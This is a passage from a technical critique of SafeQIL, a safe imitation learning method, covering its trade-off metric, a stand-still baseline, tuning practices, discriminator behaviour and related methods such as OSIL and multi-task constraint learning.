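A second version of the ratio penalises methods whose results vary between training runs. It adds one standard deviation to the average cost and subtracts one standard deviation from the average reward, for both the method and plain SAC. On the Button task, this raises SafeQIL's cost from 70 to 143 and lowers its reward from −3.8 to −6.9. The table gives the ordinary ratio, with the penalised version in brackets.

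| Method | Goal | Circle | Button | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeQIL | 0.38 (0.32) | 1.71 (1.50) | 0.64 (0.39) | 0.54 (0.37) |
| ICRL, own settings | unsafe (unsafe) | 1.06 (0.66) | 0.26 (unsafe) | 0.17 (0.06) |
| ICRL, VICRL's settings | 0.13 (unsafe) | 1.06 (0.76) | 0.28 (0.17) | 1.16 (0.23) |
| VICRL | unsafe (unsafe) | 1.78 (1.76) | 0.51 (0.32) | 0.11 (0.04) |
| SAC-GAIL | 0.12 (unsafe) | 1.14 (0.88) | 0.68 (0.34) | 1.30 (0.58) |

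SafeQIL ranks first on Goal by both the ordinary and the penalised ratio. On Button, SAC-GAIL has the higher ordinary ratio, but Papadopoulos and Vouros choose SafeQIL because of the penalised one. SafeQIL ranks second on the other two tasks by the penalised ratio. They conclude that it is the most reliable method overall, because each of its rivals does badly on at least one task.

The ratio gives some odd results, though. The human demonstrator had no violations on any task and earned five times plain SAC's reward on Push, so they should score well on any sensible measure. But the ratio treats that higher reward as a "drop" of −397%, which gives the human a score of −0.25 on Push, below every learned method. On Circle, the human scores 1.70, just behind SafeQIL's 1.71, although SafeQIL's robot spent 29 steps outside the walls and the human's spent none.

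A method that barely improves safety can also score well on the ratio if it gives up very little reward. With VICRL's settings, ICRL scores 1.16 on Push, more than twice SafeQIL's 0.54, but ICRL's cost is three times SafeQIL's.

### An agent that stands still

A robot that never moves is a useful check on this score. If it earns no reward and incurs no cost, both drops are 100% and its ratio is 1.0 on every task, with or without the penalty for variation. It scores better than SafeQIL on Goal, Button and Push, and worse only on Circle. On Goal and Button, it scores better than every learned method in the comparison.

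Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports similar results from a test in which agents had to create patterns without causing side effects. Across a range of penalty settings, every trained agent scored worse than an agent that took no actions.

Under the reward formulas, a standing robot earns zero reward because all four tasks reward only movement. Its zero cost is a little less certain, because the documentation doesn't state it explicitly. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* page, the simulator keeps a minimum distance, called the keepout, between objects when it places them at random. In *engine.py*, a hazard has a default keepout of 0.4 and a radius of 0.3, so the robot should start outside it. Gremlins move, but only around a small circle, and their keepout contains the whole path, based on a comment in the code.

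Individual tasks can override these defaults, but the demonstrations support the same conclusion. The human had zero cost on every task, so none of the recorded episodes can have started inside a hazard.

On Button and Push, SafeQIL's reward was below zero and its cost was above zero, so a robot that stands still does better on both measures, regardless of how the ratio works.

On the Goal task, SafeQIL did at least earn some reward. But a designer could get more reward for the same average cost by running plain SAC in 70% of episodes and leaving the robot switched off in the rest. Any such mixture reduces reward and cost by the same percentage, so its ratio is always 1. A method with a ratio below 1 therefore earns less than the mixture that has the same average cost:

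| Task | Average cost | SafeQIL's reward | Reward from mixing SAC and standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 34 | 5.3 | 19.1 |
| Circle | 29 | 27.1 | 4.4 |
| Button | 70 | −3.8 | 4.6 |
| Push | 57 | −0.6 | 0.3 |

On Circle, SafeQIL earned six times as much reward as the mixture, so it had learned something about combining reward with safety. The results on the other three tasks don't show this.

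Few designers would want to use the mixture. On the Button task, it would leave the robot idle in 77% of episodes and incur an average cost of 299 in the rest. Someone who cares about the worst episodes might prefer SafeQIL's average cost of 70, if all of its training runs reliably stayed near that figure. Standing still can also be dangerous, as when a car stops on a motorway. But a method that learns from 40 demonstrations and a million steps of practice should be able to beat a policy that uses no demonstrations or safety information.

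### Tuning with costs the agent can't see

Papadopoulos and Vouros used the true cost to tune both SafeQIL and the methods they compared it with, even though SafeQIL is meant for problems where nobody can measure that cost.

The weight chosen for SafeQIL's smoothing term was 0.01 for Goal, 0.001 for Circle and Push, and 0.0005 for Button. The largest is 20 times the smallest, so a designer couldn't simply tune the weight on one task and reuse it on the next. ICRL and VICRL were tuned by first comparing several complete sets of settings on Goal, then trying eight values of one remaining setting on each task.

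The paper doesn't report SafeQIL's costs with other weights, but the two versions of ICRL show how much settings can matter. On Circle, ICRL had a reward of 28 and a cost of 178 with one set, and a reward of 8 and a cost of 34 with the other. A designer who couldn't measure cost would probably pick the first version for its higher reward.

Choosing the best of several noisy results also makes a method look better than it is. Suppose six settings all have a true average cost of 50, and the measured averages vary around it with a standard deviation of 10. The lowest of the six measured averages will be about 37 on average. If Papadopoulos and Vouros reported the same runs they used for tuning, their figures contain some of this bias. It would also affect the rival methods, which they tuned in the same way. Reporting new runs with the chosen settings would remove the bias.

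A designer without a cost signal could ask an expert to watch test episodes and count the violations, but that could be a lot of work. Testing six settings with three seeds and 40 episodes each would produce 720 episodes, or 720,000 steps on most of these tasks, compared with the million steps in one SafeQIL training run. Labels for that many steps would also be enough to train a cost critic, and the designer could then consider a method that uses costs directly.

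### Different starting points

SafeQIL builds on SAC, while ICRL and VICRL build on PPO. Comparing all three with plain SAC therefore mixes the effect of each safety method with the difference between SAC and PPO.

The choice of baseline matters most on Circle. Plain PPO with VICRL's settings earned 33 points there, compared with SAC's 59, and had a cost of 409. Relative to that version of PPO, VICRL removed 99% of the cost and gave up 19% of the reward. The ratio of cost reduction to reward loss is therefore about 5.1, compared with 1.78 relative to SAC. On Button, ICRL with its own settings reduced cost by 26% relative to SAC but by 52% relative to PPO. On Button and Push, VICRL still lost more than 100% of the reward relative to PPO.

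With its own settings, ICRL also trained for 500,000 steps, half as many as SafeQIL. Papadopoulos and Vouros recognised this problem, so they also ran ICRL with VICRL's settings. A cleaner test would build all the safety methods on the same algorithm and train them for the same number of steps.

### What a low cost would be

Safety-Gymnasium's task pages don't set a cost limit, so researchers choose their own. Spoor and colleagues used 25 per episode in their study of Lagrangian methods, and Hu and colleagues used 10 in their comparison of offline methods. Among the learned policies in the main comparison of methods, only VICRL on Circle had an average cost below either limit. The next lowest was SafeQIL's 29, on the same task.

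Those limits come from studies in which the methods could use the cost, which makes the problem easier. Spoor and colleagues' agents could measure it directly. With the ordinary Lagrangian update, they met the cost limit of 25 at some point in training on all four tasks, which also involved circles, goals, buttons and pushing. Their study may have used different robots and difficulty levels, so it gives only a rough sense of what is possible.

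Hu and colleagues' Q-learning Penalized Transformer earned negative rewards on its two button-pressing tasks with a car, even though it had access to costs. SafeQIL's poor result on Button may therefore be due as much to the difficulty of the task as to the method.

Papadopoulos and Vouros don't include any method that learns from costs. Training one on the same tasks for the same number of steps would help show how much of the gap between SafeQIL and the human comes from training without costs.

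They also leave out behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy the demonstrator's action in each state. It needs neither costs nor practice, so the robot breaks no rules while learning. SafeQIL's reported costs come from tests after training, so they exclude any violations during its million steps of practice. BC-Safe, the version in Hu and colleagues' comparison, almost always stayed within the cost limit, though it had more varied training data. Without this baseline, we can't tell whether SafeQIL's practice made it safer than a plain copy of the demonstrations.

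### The gap to the human

The human demonstrator completed all four tasks without violations and earned more reward than SafeQIL on three of them. On Push, the human also earned far more than plain SAC, which has no safety constraints. So the low rewards on Button and Push aren't an unavoidable result of acting safely.

The human may have had an advantage, however. According to Safety-Gymnasium, the robot's sensors detect only nearby objects. Someone who can see the whole scene while steering can plan a route around hazards the robot hasn't detected yet. A fairer test would show the demonstrator only what the robot can sense.

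HASARD's *Deliver items without exceeding the carrying load*, a page about a different set of safe reinforcement learning tasks, reports that a human expert also outperformed every method tested, even those that use costs. The methods included a PID Lagrangian agent, a version of Sauté RL and an agent that treated costs as negative rewards. Treating costs as negative rewards is the simplest way to blend reward and safety. It sometimes gave reasonable results but couldn't guarantee that the agent would stay within its cost budget.

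## When does "unlike the demonstrations" fail to mean "unsafe"?

SafeQIL estimates a state's safety from how closely the state resembles the demonstrations. This works if the demonstrator visited states close to every safe state that matters and no dangerous state looks like a demonstrated one, but either condition can fail.

### Two kinds of error

Suppose a delivery robot's demonstrator always used the front corridor because the parcels arrived there. The back corridor is just as safe, but none of the recordings include it, so φ is low there and the robot avoids it. ICRL would be less likely to make this mistake, because it treats a route as possibly unsafe only if the expert gave up reward by not taking it. SafeQIL's discriminator doesn't use reward, so it can't distinguish a route the expert avoided from one the expert didn't need.

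The opposite error, where unsafe behaviour looks like the demonstrations, is more serious. Suppose a demonstrator drives through a junction 50 times, always on green, and the recorded state includes the car's position and speed but not the colour of the light. Driving through on red then produces the same recorded state, so φ is high.

At the fork, either error can lead to the wrong choice. If the middle state is harmless but has φ = 0.1, SafeQIL's blended reward makes the shortcut worth 6.3, so the agent takes the detour and gives up 4 points without being any safer. If the middle state is dangerous but has φ = 0.9, the shortcut is worth 11.6 and the agent takes it. The agent can't correct these errors through practice because it never finds out whether a step caused harm. Papadopoulos and Vouros acknowledge that SafeQIL relies on the coverage and quality of the demonstrations, and that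 φ may be badly calibrated far from them.

### What an ideal discriminator measures

Even a perfect discriminator wouldn't measure safety, as we can see by deriving the ideal φ from the loss. If a state has density p_D among the demonstrated states and p_B among the rollouts, it contributes the following (leaving out the smoothing term and a constant factor):

−p_D log φ − p_B log(1 − φ)

Setting the derivative with respect to φ to zero gives p_D/φ = p_B/(1 − φ), and therefore

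φ = p_D / (p_D + p_B)

The formula for φ in the account of SafeQIL's training has no term for harm. If the agent waits in a safe parking spot nine times as often as the demonstrator did, φ there is 0.1. If neither visits a state, the formula gives 0/0 and φ is whatever value the network extrapolates.

As shown earlier, an agent whose rollouts match the demonstrations gets φ = 0.5, which lowers its blended reward even in safe states. This problem starts well before the match is perfect. Suppose a fraction f of the replay buffer matches the demonstrations and the rest lies in other states. In demonstrated states, φ is then 1/(1 + f), and the blended reward is negative if the task reward is below f × log(1 + f). At the demonstrator's average task reward of 0.011 per step on the Goal task, the blended reward for a demonstrated step becomes negative once about 11% of the buffer matches the demonstrations.

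This doesn't necessarily change which states rank highest, because unfamiliar states have even larger penalties. But at φ = 0.5, differences in task reward between familiar states are half as large, so a soft policy chooses less reliably between them.

The agent's early exploration helps by keeping f low. For Discriminator-Actor-Critic, Kostrikov and colleagues considered reweighting the replay buffer so that the discriminator would compare the demonstrator only with the current policy. They left this out because the weights are hard to estimate and training worked well without them. In SafeQIL, this reweighting would push φ towards 0.5 faster as the agent improved.

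### What the smoothing term changes

SafeQIL's gradient penalty smooths φ by pulling its slope towards 1. Kostrikov and colleagues use the same kind of penalty because a discriminator trained on a replay buffer can easily overfit.

To see its effect, suppose a demonstrated state and a rollout state are 0.05 units apart and φ changes at a constant rate between them. Minimising the full loss for this pair gives the following values:

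| Weight on the smoothing term | φ at the demonstrated state | φ at the rollout state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | close to 1 | close to 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Papadopoulos and Vouros used all of these weights. If the rollout state is just inside a hazard, the smallest weight is best, because the larger ones make the two states look alike. If the rollout state is harmless and the demonstrator just happened to miss it, a larger weight is better.

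The best weight therefore depends on how close safe and unsafe states are, which varies from task to task. It also depends on the units. If the 0.05 were in metres, recording it as 5 centimetres would let φ separate the two states almost completely, even at a weight of 0.01. This probably explains why the weight needed tuning for each task.

The term has little effect when the agent already matches the demonstrations. The ideal φ is then 0.5 everywhere, and the term pushes φ towards having some slope, but for a state variable with a standard deviation of 1, a weight of 0.01 would produce a slope of only about 0.0025.

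### Why the agent may prefer to end the episode

Low values of φ can also cause termination bias, an incentive to end an episode early to avoid further negative rewards. This happens because most algorithms implicitly assign zero reward to everything after an episode ends. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that using log φ as the reward makes imitation learners fail on tasks that reward survival. Another common reward, log φ − log(1 − φ), can be positive, but it tends to be negative early in training, when the discriminator can easily tell the agent from the expert. Agents then often learn to finish early instead of imitating the expert.

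SafeQIL adds task reward, but at φ = 0.5 the blended reward is positive only if the task reward exceeds 0.69 per step. The demonstrator earns 0.011 per step on Goal, so continuing indefinitely at that rate would give a blended return of about −34 with γ = 0.99. An agent that imitated the demonstrator perfectly could therefore get a higher blended return by crashing, if a crash ended the episode. The demonstration loss works against this because it uses the full task reward on demonstrated steps. We can learn little about this problem from SafeQIL's results, since at least three of its four test tasks continue until time runs out.

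Kostrikov and colleagues add a state that means "the episode is over" to both the demonstrations and the buffer, so that they can learn a reward for what follows an episode. This state has an extra indicator set to one and zeros everywhere else, and the discriminator scores it like any other state. If SafeQIL did this and φ were 0.01 in that state, the penalty for ending the episode would be about 450 points. However, the state is the same however the episode ended. If the demonstrator's episodes end in success and the agent's end in crashes, φ may be fairly high there, and the penalty for crashing would be much smaller.

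In their tests, the sign of the reward alone could have a large effect. They gave a hopping robot the always-positive reward −log(1 − φ) with φ fixed at 0.5, as if the discriminator had learned nothing. The robot still earned about a third of the expert's return, more than behaviour cloning did, because any positive reward rewarded it for staying upright.

### Do more demonstrations help?

More demonstrations should cover more safe states and so cause fewer false alarms. Papadopoulos and Vouros tested this on the Goal and Push tasks with up to eight times as many demonstrations. The table gives SafeQIL's averages and standard deviations over three training runs.

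| Demonstrations | Goal: reward | Goal: cost | Push: reward | Push: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5.27 ± 1.85 | 34.22 ± 2.71 | −0.62 ± 0.65 | 57.20 ± 30.02 |
| 80 | 3.17 ± 0.95 | 29.50 ± 9.95 | −3.38 ± 2.97 | 58.10 ± 17.86 |
| 160 | 11.30 ± 1.95 | 34.14 ± 10.66 | −2.63 ± 3.28 | 100.13 ± 10.22 |
| 320 | 6.64 ± 6.76 | 43.91 ± 8.40 | −1.67 ± 1.01 | 77.28 ± 44.47 |

They conclude that nearly all the methods, including SafeQIL, generally perform worse as the dataset grows. They suggest that the demonstrator's strategy drifted over the several days of data collection. The demonstrator may have solved the same layout in different ways, leaving the algorithms to reconcile conflicting actions in similar states. In SafeQIL, similar states could then get conflicting caps.

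The human's scores suggest that something did change. Each larger dataset contains the smaller ones, so we can work out the average reward of each new batch:

| Batch | Human's reward, Goal | Human's reward, Push |
|---|---|---|
| First 40 | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| Next 40 | 11.4 | 8.4 |
| Next 80 | 12.1 | 9.3 |
| Last 160 | 13.1 | 9.3 |

The demonstrator became more skilled with practice and may well have changed routes. Under the formula for φ, this could hurt SafeQIL even without conflicting actions. Suppose a safe state makes up 4% of the steps in the first 40 demonstrations but never appears again because the human has found a better route. Its share of the full set of 320 is then 0.5%. If the state makes up 1% of the agent's steps, its φ falls from 0.8 to 0.33, although it is as safe as before.

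But the results are too noisy to show that more data made SafeQIL less safe. On Goal, the 95% confidence interval for the change in cost between 40 and 320 demonstrations runs from a fall of about 9 to a rise of about 28. On Push, the rise in cost from 57 to 100 between 40 and 160 demonstrations could also be due to chance. The rise between 80 and 160 barely passes a standard significance test, but four dataset sizes and two tasks give 12 such comparisons of cost, so one could easily pass by chance.

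One of the clearest changes is an improvement on Goal, where SafeQIL earned twice as much reward with 160 demonstrations as with 40, at the same average cost. The ordinary trade-off ratio rose from 0.38 to 0.52 over this range, then dropped to 0.14 at 320. Only the version of the ratio that penalises variation between runs fell steadily, and three runs give a poor estimate of variation.

Papadopoulos and Vouros also retuned the smoothing weight for each dataset size. Between 80 and 160 demonstrations, where the results changed most, they reduced it from 0.05 to 0.0005 on Goal and from 0.01 to 0.0005 on Push. The weight changes φ everywhere, so it could account for much of the change in results.

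The other methods' results don't follow a steady trend either. VICRL's average cost on Goal was 63, 33, 63 and 55 at the four sizes, and its reward was 22, 0.4, 21 and 13. Drift that builds up over time wouldn't easily explain a sudden change that then reverses.

A better test of drift would compare 40 demonstrations from one session with 40 from all sessions, using the same smoothing weight and many more training runs. Papadopoulos and Vouros propose giving the networks a memory of recent steps so they can identify which strategy the human was using. That could help with conflicting actions, but it wouldn't show whether a route nobody demonstrated is safe.

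### Learning one constraint from several tasks

Repeating one task mostly adds more examples of the same places, while different tasks take the expert to new places where the same dangers apply. A kitchen robot shouldn't break plates whether it is making toast or washing up. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses this to infer a single constraint from several tasks with different, known rewards.

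Demonstrations of one task aren't enough to identify unsafe states. A soft policy has some chance of reaching every reachable state, so a method that looks for differences between the agent and the expert tends to forbid everything the expert didn't do, whether or not it was dangerous. With several tasks, an expert's visit to a state during any one of them is evidence that the state is safe for all of them.

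Like ICRL, their algorithm alternates between training policies and updating the constraint, but it trains a separate policy for each task and pools the data from all tasks to update one shared constraint.

They tested it in a simulated maze where a four-legged robot could walk through the walls, at a cost of 1 per step. The ten tasks had goals in different cells of the right-hand column, and the experts were policies trained with the true constraint. Kim and colleagues show the inferred walls on a 10 × 10 grid, which has 36 wall cells and 64 free ones. Counting the free cells that each approach wrongly marked as walls gives:

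| How the constraint was learned | Free cells marked as walls |
|---|---|
| From one task | 15 |
| Ten tasks separately, then averaged | 16 |
| Ten tasks separately, then taking the highest value | 33 |
| Ten tasks together | 0 |

All four found every real wall, but the single-task constraint also blocked seven of the ten goals, so an agent that obeyed it couldn't have completed those tasks. Combining ten separately trained networks didn't help, because each had learned to forbid places that only the other tasks required.

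The maze suits the method because the ten goals send the experts through most of the free space. A safe room that no task required entering would still look unsafe. Kim and colleagues prove that experts on enough different tasks can identify the constraint exactly, but their condition requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, which would be 400 for a 10 × 10 grid with four moves. They also prove a weaker guarantee, that the learned constraint works well on average for new tasks of the same kind. The number of tasks needed for this guarantee grows with the square of the episode length.

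The same idea might help SafeQIL. A designer could train φ on demonstrations of several tasks, so that the back corridor counted as familiar if it appeared in the demonstrations of any task. The discriminator would have to ignore inputs that identify the task, such as the position of the goal, or it could still treat the corridor as unfamiliar in tasks whose demonstrations didn't include it.

### Learning from examples of what to avoid

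Another remedy is to collect examples of unsafe behaviour. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) assumes that the learner has a small set of "non-preferred" trajectories, which do the task well but break the safety rules badly, such as recordings of drivers running red lights. The learner also has a much larger set of unlabelled trajectories, which do the task well but vary in safety. Neither set records rewards or costs, and the learner can't practise in the environment. *SafeMIL* (2025) also learns from a few non-preferred trajectories and many unlabelled ones.

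OSIL trains a network that gives each state-action pair a cost between 0 and 1. It compares short sequences of five steps, one from each set. If their total discounted costs are C_N for the non-preferred sequence and C_U for the unlabelled one, the model's probability that the non-preferred one is worse is

exp(C_N) / (exp(C_N) + exp(C_U))

Training raises this probability. Some comparisons are wrong because the unlabelled set also contains unsafe behaviour, but the non-preferred trajectories are worse on average. A second loss makes the internal representations of steps from the same short sequence similar, which led to safer policies on most tasks.

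OSIL then trains a cost critic on these estimates and a policy that minimises

imitation error + α × Q_c

The first term keeps the policy close to the unlabelled data. This substitutes for the missing reward because all of those trajectories do the task well. The weight α rises when the policy's actions have higher predicted costs than those in the data.

Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL on six tasks from the DSRL benchmark, with 50 non-preferred trajectories for each and five training runs. They report that, averaged over the tasks, it was nearly 2.8 times better on safety than the next best method, without losing reward. Their cost scale sets 0 at the cost of a policy trained with the true rewards and costs, so the 2.8 figure seems to compare how far each method's cost was above that reference, not how many violations it had.

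They also trained OSIL with the true costs to see how much the cost estimates mattered. The results were almost the same on three speed-limit tasks, but the true costs worked better on Circle. On Goal and Button, the estimated costs produced a safe policy but lower reward, so OSIL can also be too cautious.

On Circle, OSIL became less safe as the number of non-preferred trajectories fell from 50 to 5, but it still beat the other methods. It also beat them when a fifth of the non-preferred trajectories were mislabelled, though its results worsened as the share of wrong labels increased.

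The non-preferred examples have to be successful at the task. When Burnwal and colleagues used unsafe trajectories with low reward instead, no method learned to be safe on either task they tried. A robot can earn a low reward by standing still, circling or driving the wrong way, and a few examples can't cover all the ways to fail.

The examples also have to cover the dangers. If they include red lights but no icy roads, the comparisons give OSIL no signal to assign a high cost to driving fast on ice. SafeQIL's discriminator would probably flag an icy road if no demonstrator had driven on one and the state recorded the ice, but it would also flag an unfamiliar dry road.
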